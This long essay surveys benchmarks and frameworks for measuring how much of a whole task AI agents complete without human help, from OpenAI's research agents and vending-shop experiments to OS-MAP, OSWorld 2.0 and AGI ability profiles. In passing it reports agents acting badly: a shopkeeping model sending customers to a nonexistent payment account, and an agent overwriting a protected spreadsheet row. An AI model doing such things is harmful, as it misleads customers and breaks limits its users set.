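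OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But on tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes involved at least one human intervention, so the agents' unaided success rate was less than half their overall success rate.

That figure is probably the best available evidence on vertical generality inside an AI company, though it is rough. It counts a one-line reminder the same as steering an agent away from a hopeless approach. It also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they probably kept many that they expected agents to fail, so the rate of unaided success across all research tasks of that length may well be lower.

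OpenAI's other figures reflect how much the agents work more than how much they can do alone. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Workdays measure time spent rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time.

OpenAI also classified the agents' output by phase of research, using another scheme from Epoch AI. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text they produced. This is weak evidence that agents don't plan, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the project's code. But it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still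 set the priorities.

OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If agents took over all the coding, they would gradually lose credit for it, as with the calculator, in any score that weights subtasks by the hours people currently spend on them.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when nobody makes the research decisions for them. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables is no longer the kind the model was designed for. The agents couldn't look up the answers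 because the papers weren't public.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for renting processors, its own computer and access to the web. Both ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act). They were asked to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1, both clear rejections.

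The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to AI reviewing services, collected the reviews by email and typeset the finished papers. The original authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting.

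The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, and when none worked, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no useful way to do it. One of the original authors called that inference "a huge leap". A copy of the model acting as a reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

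This result shows a weakness in measuring vertical generality as a fraction of subtasks. The agents might have done nine-tenths of the subtasks in a research paper, but they didn't recognise that the evidence was too thin and decide to start over, and without those steps the rest was of little use. tailcalled's measure gives every subtask equal weight. Weighting by time would hardly help, since a good researcher may need only a minute to see that an experiment was too small. Publishing the share of completed tasks alongside the share of subtasks would at least make the problem visible, since here it would show that the agents did most of the subtasks but completed neither of the two tasks.

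Kirgis and colleagues recorded three human interventions, which makes it possible to ask whether each was outside help:

- They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the agents' sessions. This was help if the system is the model and its harness, but it was no part of the research.
- They gave the agents 24 more hours. This changed the resource budget, and nobody did a subtask for the agents.
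- They asked for a more readable rewrite because the drafts were inscrutable. The agents did the rewriting, but people had noticed that it was necessary, which is a cognitive subtask of writing a paper.

The original researchers had also formulated the research questions, though they gave no hints about promising approaches. If the task is to answer a given question, the question is part of the environment. But if the task is to do research as OpenAI's R&D group does, choosing the question is one of the most important subtasks, and the agents did not attempt it.

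The experiment was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The instructions called for a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the paper on negative results. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted the papers either, and it too criticised the hand-picked test cases and the sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

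Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw most of the same failures. This agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way from the earlier agents, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find and use a real dataset in which the character of the data had changed, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, so the results do not establish an upper limit on what current systems can do.

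Agents do much better when someone else has settled what counts as success. In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But people had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and decided that the result was worth publishing. A model that gets full marks has complete vertical generality at reproducing research, though it may still be far from complete vertical generality at doing research.

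### Running a shop

A shop seems to offer a cleaner test, because it has to earn the money it spends. The decisions are also much easier than those in AI research. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) simulates a vending machine business run by an AI agent, which must order stock, set prices and keep enough cash to cover its costs. Each subtask is very simple, so the benchmark isolates long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a task sensibly over a long period. The agents' performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. The stronger models usually made a profit, but some of their runs still collapsed after the agent forgot an order or misunderstood when a delivery would arrive.

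An evaluator who tested each of those subtasks separately might conclude that the agent could do all of them and give it a vertical generality of 1, even though the agent could still bankrupt the business. To count as able to do a subtask, the system has to do it at the right moment, as often as the task requires, with whatever it has remembered from earlier. The length of a task therefore matters even when none of its steps is hard.

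*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, describes how Vending-Bench 2 extends the business to a simulated year, while its Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine. Competition brings the test closer to an environment that doesn't favour the agent, because a rival can undercut its prices. The environment is still protected, because the designers created suppliers for the agent to buy from and nobody has to move physical stock.

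The final bank balance is a poor measure of vertical generality. Two agents could end the year with the same profit even if one ran the business steadily and the other made a large profit on one product and then failed to reorder it. An owner could leave only the first agent unattended for another year. *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, which is why other benchmarks add measures of progress, profiles of separate abilities, or records of which actions made or lost money.

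Anthropic and Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, tried the idea with real goods in 2025. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, searched for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and did the other physical work. The shop lost money in its first trial. Claude sold some items for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of several times the usual price for a pack of soft drinks.

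The physical work doesn't count against Claude on tailcalled's measure. The customers, mostly employees of an AI company, are harder to classify. They bought things partly out of curiosity and enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper, so they were both kinder and more hostile than ordinary shoppers. The clearest favour came from the owners, who kept the shop open after it lost money because they wanted to see what would happen, a reason a landlord or a bank would not have had.

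In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking customers and stock, and had it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business did better, but because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

A shop that had to support its AI would also have to pay for the AI's computing. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A shopkeeping agent would need much less, but very few vending machines take in close to $600 a day. An agent could therefore run its machine flawlessly and still earn less than its computing costs. It would not be cost-efficient, but it could still have complete vertical generality on the task.

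### The model, its tools and its company

Project Vend's shopkeeper could be the Claude model, the model together with its tools, or the whole arrangement that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran. Each choice gives a different vertical score. Suppose, with invented figures, that running a small shop has ten cognitive subtasks:

| What counts as the system | Subtasks it can do | Vertical generality | Outside help it still needs |
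|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Choose products, assess suppliers, set prices, negotiate, answer customers | 0.5 | Someone to supply the facts and remember everything |
| The model with its tools | The same five, plus track orders, keep accounts and check payments | 0.8 | Someone to choose the site and handle the legal paperwork |
| The company that runs it | All ten | 1 | None beyond what any shop gets |

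As long as the task stays the same and the parts don't interfere with each other, drawing the boundary wider can only raise the score, because work that counted as outside help now counts as the system's own. At the widest boundary, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the score, since a company with a human shopkeeper would also get 1. The respondent in the LessWrong exchange was right to object to giving an AI credit for resources its owners had obtained.

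The narrowest boundary, which includes only the model, is not very informative either. A language model on its own can't send an email or remember yesterday's orders, so nobody would use it to run a shop. The software around a model, called a harness, can also greatly change its score on other tests, such as unfamiliar games. The most useful boundary usually includes the model and its tools, because that is what a customer would use.

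But tools contain human thought. When Anthropic's staff required the shopkeeper to check prices before quoting them, they supplied judgment that the model had lacked. If designers could add instructions without limit, they could write the answer to every difficulty into the harness and call the result autonomous. Kirgis and colleagues sensibly changed the harness only in ways that would apply to machine-learning research generally, and gave the agents no guidance specific to either question. By the same standard, an instruction to check prices is part of the shopkeeper's tools because it would be useful in any shop, but a message warning it that the customer now asking for a discount is lying would be outside help.

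## Computer-use agents rated on breadth and depth

*OS-MAP*, a benchmark from July 2025, tests computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary desktop computer by looking at screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. Its depth axis measures independence from human intervention, with five levels of automation based on how much of the plan people put into the agent's instructions. Its breadth axis has three scopes of generalisation.

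The levels describe how the user and the agent divide the work. *OS-MAP* gives the example of a user who wants new desktop wallpaper every day. At L1, the lowest level, the user might tell the agent which menu to open and which picture to click. At L4, the user asks for the last five days' Bing wallpapers for Italy and a schedule that changes them at midnight, and the agent works out the steps. For each level, the last two columns below give the share of tasks completed by the best agent and by people.

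| Level | The agent's part | The user's part | Tasks | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, reactive executor | Carries out single operations | Plans every step | 25 | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| L2, deterministic planner | Plans and acts while everything goes as expected | Breaks down larger goals, steps in after failures | 234 | 15.1% | 74.8% |
| L3, adaptive agent | Also copes with surprises, such as a pop-up | Sets the goal, doesn't need to watch | 115 | 2.7% | 65.2% |
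| L4, global conductor | Breaks down a large goal and coordinates several programs | Sets the goal, checks the result | 42 | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| L5, proactive companion | Anticipates needs and starts work unasked | Doesn't need to ask | 0 | – | – |

The scopes describe how widely an agent succeeds. An S1 agent handles a single scenario, such as managing a calendar. An S2 agent handles several scenarios in one domain, such as editing documents, sending emails and scheduling meetings for work. An S3 agent does this in most or all of six domains: work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management. To base these domains on how people use their devices, the team started with an industry report on mobile apps, removed phone-specific uses such as payments, and added office work.

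About 60% of the 416 tasks come from OSWorld, an earlier benchmark, and the team relabelled them to fit the new levels. Nine computer science students did the annotation, which took about 600 hours. For each new task, they wrote the instruction, prepared the computer's starting state, did the task by hand to record a correct result, and wrote a program to compare an agent's result with theirs. Two other annotators then checked the task. In one L4 task, the agent has to follow a to-do list entry by downloading a report from the OECD's website, putting it through Google Translate and emailing the translation to a colleague. The task was meant to include six reports, but was cut to one because downloads were slow and the translation tool and email program both had size limits.

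An agent passes this task only if the right email arrives. An agent that finds and translates the report but doesn't attach it scores zero, the same as one that never opened the browser.

### Results on the grid

The best agent's overall success rate was 11.5%, compared with 71.9% for people. Some decline at the higher levels is expected because people also found them harder, but the best agents declined relative to people too. They did half as well as people at L1, a fifth as well at L2 and about 4% as well at L3 and L4. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed one L4 task, and no other agent completed any.

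Agents didn't always do worse at higher levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every L1 task but completed 3.8% of those at L2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better at L2 than at L1. L1 tasks require the agent to follow given steps exactly, and the general-purpose models often went straight to a web address or used a command line instead. There were only 25 L1 tasks, so these differences could easily be noise. Still, an agent that follows steps poorly may be able to do more of a task by itself than one that follows them well.

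*OS-MAP* reports success rates by level but not by scope, so it places agents on the grid by judgment, using published results, product descriptions and the team's experience. General-purpose models can plan for almost any scenario but often fail to recover from common errors, so they are rated as wide in scope and only moderately automated. Siri is low on both axes. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, is narrow but more automated. No agent is in the corner for high automation across all domains.

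Measuring scores for every part of the grid would require many more tasks. The benchmark has 45 scenarios but only 42 tasks at L4, so it can't test even one L4 task in each scenario. The axes also aren't fully independent, because a deep task on a computer often needs some breadth. An agent that could only manage email would fail the OECD task because the task also involves a to-do list, a website and a translation tool.

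The depth axis is close to vertical generality, though nobody counted how often the agents needed help. Apart from a script that filled in passwords for Google accounts, the agents worked alone at every level, and they were instructed not to ask questions. The levels differed in how much of the plan the instruction supplied and how much could go wrong. Agents could succeed at L1 by carrying out someone else's plan, but at L4 they also had to do the planning.

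The scores are out of date. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the best agent had reached 90.2% by August 2026 on a revised version of OSWorld, the source of most of these tasks. Current agents would probably also do far better on *OS-MAP*, at least at the lower levels, which contain most of the OSWorld-style tasks.

### Doing a task well and doing all of it

The grid adapts the "Levels of AGI" scheme, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position* while working with Google DeepMind. Their depth axis is performance, or how a system compares with people on a given task. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults with the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Their breadth axis is generality,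 the range of tasks on which a system reaches the target level, rated as either narrow or general. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI".

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale that runs from tasks done entirely by people to fully autonomous AI. *OS-MAP* instead treats independence from people as the measure of performance in computer use. That is a large change, because a system can do a task extremely well and still leave most of the surrounding work to someone else.

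For example, Morris and colleagues rate Grammarly as "Expert", but on their autonomy scale, revising a text with a grammar checker is only "AI as a Tool", the lowest level that involves any AI. The writer still has to decide what to say and notice when a correction changes the meaning. Similarly, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but a team developing a drug still has to decide which protein to study and what to do once they know its shape.

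A performance rating can also hide help from people. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people could draw. In practice it might only have been "Competent", since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Skilled prompt writers were selling their prompts online. If the task is to illustrate a children's book, the person who wrote the prompt is responsible for part of the expert performance.

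Conversely, a cat that catches few mice still does the whole job of being a cat, as long as it catches enough to live on.

A performance rating is a better measure of vertical generality when the task is one a client would commission as a whole and the system gets no help. To match a median grant writer on an entire application, for example, a system would need to do nearly everything from choosing the project to defending the budget, so writing well would not be enough.

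Autonomy is also not quite the same as vertical generality. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that people may still choose a lower one. Someone who enjoys driving might take the wheel of a driverless car, which reduces the car's autonomy on that trip but not its ability to drive itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI, credits the scheme with stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but finds that it needs to specify the link between human percentiles and levels more fully.

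### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the terms "narrow" and "general" make generality binary when it comes in degrees. Their five levels range from mastery of a single task, such as one game, to the ability to do every human cognitive task.

The objection applies to the grid, which puts a Go program and a driverless taxi in the same narrow column, but it applies less well to the definition behind it, because a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. Morris and colleagues expected a general system to pass a very high share of tasks, though probably not all, and did not specify the exact share. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade breadth more finely but consider only whether an agent has mastered a task, with no levels of performance. Measuring an agent's breadth at several levels of performance would require combining the two schemes.

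Generality is one of four dimensions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the one for driverless cars, runs from complete dependence on a principal (usually a person) to no oversight. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical.

Their scale for goal complexity has six levels, starting at 0 for a system with no goal:

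- At level 1, the agent pursues a single goal fairly directly.
- At level 2, it pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions.
- At level 3, it breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly.
- At level 4, it has to balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them hard in their own right.
- At level 5, it can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones.

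They rated four systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Goal complexity can't be the same as vertical generality, because ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher goal complexity rating than AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo chose every move of its games and ChatGPT-3.5 needed someone to start each task and check the answer. Goal complexity mostly describes the size and structure of the task. It is still useful because tailcalled's measure ignores task size.

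Ranking these four systems by autonomy gives a more plausible order, with Waymo's car at the top and ChatGPT-3.5 at the bottom. But an autonomous system can still do poor work. A program that bought random shares all day would need no direction, yet it would be unfit to manage a pension fund.

Vertical generality therefore requires all three. Goal complexity describes the task, a performance threshold determines which parts of it count as done, and autonomy is how much of that work the system did without help. A statement like "this agent can prepare a two-hour expense claim to an accountant's standard without corrections" covers all three. Efficacy matters less for a measure of cognitive work, because if ChatGPT drafts an email and a person only presses "send", the person has done almost none of the thinking.

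### What partial credit hides

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, comes close to testing such claims. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, deal with an email that arrives halfway through, ask the user about an inconsistency, and review and submit the claim.

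A task has 27 checkpoints on average, which a grading program inspects after the agent finishes. Epoch AI defines two scores from the results. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks the agent completes, meaning that every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints the agent satisfies per task, which is a rough estimate of average vertical generality.

The estimate can be too low or too high. An agent that gets stuck early loses the marks for later steps it might have done correctly, while a loose check can give marks for work that doesn't meet the request. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a check of the waypoints alone would also accept a driving route. The designers searched for loopholes like this before releasing the tasks.

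Since a completed task scores 100%, the two published figures also reveal how far an agent got on the tasks it didn't finish:

partial score = C + (1 − C) × U

Here C is the share of tasks completed and U is the average score on the rest. For the three agents that could take several actions per step, this gives:

| Agent | Tasks completed (C) | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
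| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished 40% more tasks, while GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it didn't finish. Someone who wanted to delegate whole tasks would prefer Opus 4.7. Someone who planned to take over halfway might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, which also cost less per task.

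Opus 4.8 averaged 54.8%, but its success was concentrated in certain tasks. It completed a fifth of the tasks perfectly and did badly on others. If it had passed each checkpoint with a probability of 54.8%, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 27 would have been less than one in ten million.

Partial credit also hides the effect of length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed any task longer than 163 minutes, though *OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stayed high. But 44% of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour were also hard for the agents, so length wasn't the only obstacle. Some of these short tasks required quick reactions, such as closing a pop-up that kept moving while the agent decided where to click.

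The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, or submitted work without checking it, and rarely because they couldn't click a button or write code. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget again. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. Each agent had most of the separate skills, but neither kept track of the whole job, which is itself a cognitive subtask.

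The agents also guessed instead of asking for missing information. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who can supply missing facts, yet in some of the weaker runs of a visa-related task, the agent submitted an incomplete application without asking for the required financial evidence. A competent assistant would have asked for it and received it. Since the answer is available in the environment, asking a necessary question needn't count against an agent's vertical generality. Morris and colleagues go further and treat knowing when to ask for help as a prerequisite for generality. *OS-MAP* couldn't measure this ability because it instructed agents not to ask.

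An agent that finishes a fifth of its tasks but can't reliably tell which ones still needs someone to check all of them. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task, not including the cost of checking.

Newer models score much higher on OSWorld 2.0. In September 2026, OpenAI reported partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. The closer comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, though the two tests may have differed in their settings. Comparing Astra's partial score with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed would misleadingly suggest a three-and-a-half-fold improvement.

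A partial score of 72.6% could come from any completion rate from zero to 72.6%. If Astra earned 43% on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, the formula above implies that it completed about 52% of all tasks. But a better agent probably gets further before it fails. If Astra earned 60% on its unfinished tasks, it completed only about 32%.

A leaderboard kept by the software company Steel also lists completion rates. The highest it had tracked was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, while the best partial scores had passed 75%. Both figures have risen since the first results, but the gap between them has widened from about 34 to about 43 percentage points. Steel warns that its entries mix developers' own results with independent ones and use different benchmark versions, step limits and graders.

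## Profiles of ten abilities, and whether abilities rise together

An agent that forgets its instructions will make mistakes on purchase orders, expense claims and visa applications. An evaluator could therefore test the mental abilities that many tasks draw on, instead of testing a system on every task. *A Definition of AGI* does this for ten abilities. It counts a system as AGI, with a score of 100%, if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult".

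The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which grew out of more than a century of research into which test scores correlate. *M3GIA* (2024), a benchmark based on CHC, describes the theory's three levels: general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists in full, include smell, touch and bodily coordination. *A Definition of AGI* leaves these out because it covers the mind, not sensors or limbs.

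Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
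| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To test memory storage, an evaluator might ask the system to summarise the end of a novel draft it read the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0, because they didn't keep what they learned from one conversation to the next. One retrieval question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the system should reply that there was no such campaign.

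The paper specifies what a system should be able to do but doesn't provide a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train their systems on the answers, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

The paper also divides each ability's 10 points among narrower abilities. Planning gets one point, the same as skill with a mouse pointer, which an evaluator can test by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. A system that couldn't plan at all would lose only one point out of 100, though it could hardly finish any long task alone. These weights suit a survey of human abilities better than an estimate of vertical generality.

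In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its profiles are of little use for judging the strongest current models. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, estimated a 50% chance that some model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*.

### How much one zero should cost

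*A Definition of AGI* compares the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part. Adding up ten scores doesn't fit this comparison well, because a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another. The paper acknowledges that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so it recommends publishing the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to average ability scores. Suppose a system scores 80% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 72%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. A system that scored 72% on every ability would average 72% by either method.

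Both averages belong to a family called power means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the power mean with exponent p is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The lower p is, the more a weak score pulls down the result. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work as written, and the geometric mean takes its place. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. The two systems in the example get:

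| p | Nine scores of 80%, one of 0% | Ten scores of 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 72% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 72% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 72% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 72% |

Fourati averages the power mean M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. A system that scores zero on any ability can't get much above 50%, however good it is at the others, because its power mean is zero for half of the range.

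Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, because a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero. This raises the geometric mean in the example from 0% to about 21%. It also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, which would be about 31% if the floor were one thousandth. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between these floors, so the score depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

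Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean rises by three points, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 54%. Most of that increase comes from the first percentage point on memory storage. A system that scored 1% would already have a geometric mean of about 39%, though its users would barely notice the difference.

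Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is much closer than the arithmetic mean to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because scores on a test depend on how hard its designers decided to make it. A score of 18% on a set of puzzles isn't in the same units as 24% on an index of abilities.

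A stricter average also depends more on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scores 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of these narrower scores, the 60% falls to 1.4%. By this measure, a tone-deaf person would have almost no auditory ability. A deaf mathematician could score over 80% on the original index but would have a geometric mean of 0, which is a poor guide to how much work she can do.

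### When a strong ability can replace a missing one

A strong ability can make up for a missing one when it offers another way to the same result, as when the deaf mathematician reads a transcript of a lecture. AI systems rely on such substitutes all the time. A model can use its working memory to reread a project's whole file each time instead of remembering the project, and it can search for a fact instead of recalling it. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create an illusion of generality. Rereading is slow and takes a lot of computation, and it stops being practical when a task requires weeks of accumulated context.

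Whether the workaround should count depends on what the evaluator is measuring. Rereading the file bypasses the ability that a memory test is meant to measure, but it is a legitimate way to do a client's accounts as long as the accounts are right and nobody had to help. The workaround would fail only on jobs too long for it, and testing the system on tasks of different lengths would show where that happens.

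When a system can't work around a missing ability, the share of tasks it fails depends on how many abilities each task requires. If a system has nine of ten abilities, and a list has one task for each possible combination of k abilities, the system can complete (10 − k) ÷ 10 of the tasks. That is 90% if each task requires one ability, 70% if each requires three, and none if each requires all ten. The arithmetic mean of the ability scores is therefore a roughly accurate measure of performance on tasks that each test one ability, and the lowest score is accurate for tasks that require all ten.

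Most real tasks are somewhere in between. *A Definition of AGI* notes that understanding a film requires hearing, vision and working memory together. But if k is at least 2, the system in this example can still contribute to every task, because it has at least one of the required abilities. A system that lacks an ability can therefore keep its horizontal generality and still be unable to finish most of its tasks.

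### Comparing systems with people

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others. The list has no separate faculty for mathematics or for reading and writing, the two areas in which GPT-5 got full marks. It also omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though the team would still measure it. The same system could therefore get quite different equally weighted totals under the two schemes.

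Burnell and colleagues would give a system a broad set of tests for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training, and have independent auditors check the results. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms, and Burnell and colleagues don't propose a total score.

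This is a clearer standard than a "well-educated adult", but it was still a plan when they published it, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Good tests were scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on the data science platform Kaggle to build the missing evaluations.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. *A Definition of AGI* regards web search as a way of hiding poor recall, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Testing the whole system suits vertical generality better, as it did with Project Vend's shopkeeper.

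Human comparisons are also weak because a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against inferring human-like mental processes from human-level results. They examine Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but on one standard experiment, other language models given only a description of the task performed nearly as well.

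A system doesn't have to think like a person to do useful work, so this warning matters here mainly when a test score stops predicting performance on other tasks. That may already have happened with GPT-4. It got full marks for working memory with text, in exercises such as adding a number to a short list and reversing it, yet *A Definition of AGI* gives "imprecise working memory" as one reason why it struggled to read long documents and proofread carefully.

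### The general factor

People who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between such tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If every pair of ten abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. If the abilities varied independently, each would be like a coin toss, and only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them.

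The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single variable, the general factor or *g*, explains it. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes the same idea for AI benchmarks. In simplified form:

score of a model on a test = loading of the test × general ability of the model + remainder

The loading is how strongly the test depends on general ability, and the remainder is whatever is specific to that test. The opposite extreme is a theory in which every benchmark measures a separate ability. *AI Cartography* describes this as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

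Researchers usually report how much of the variation in scores the largest factor explains. When n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share for the first principal component, a close relative of the general factor, is:

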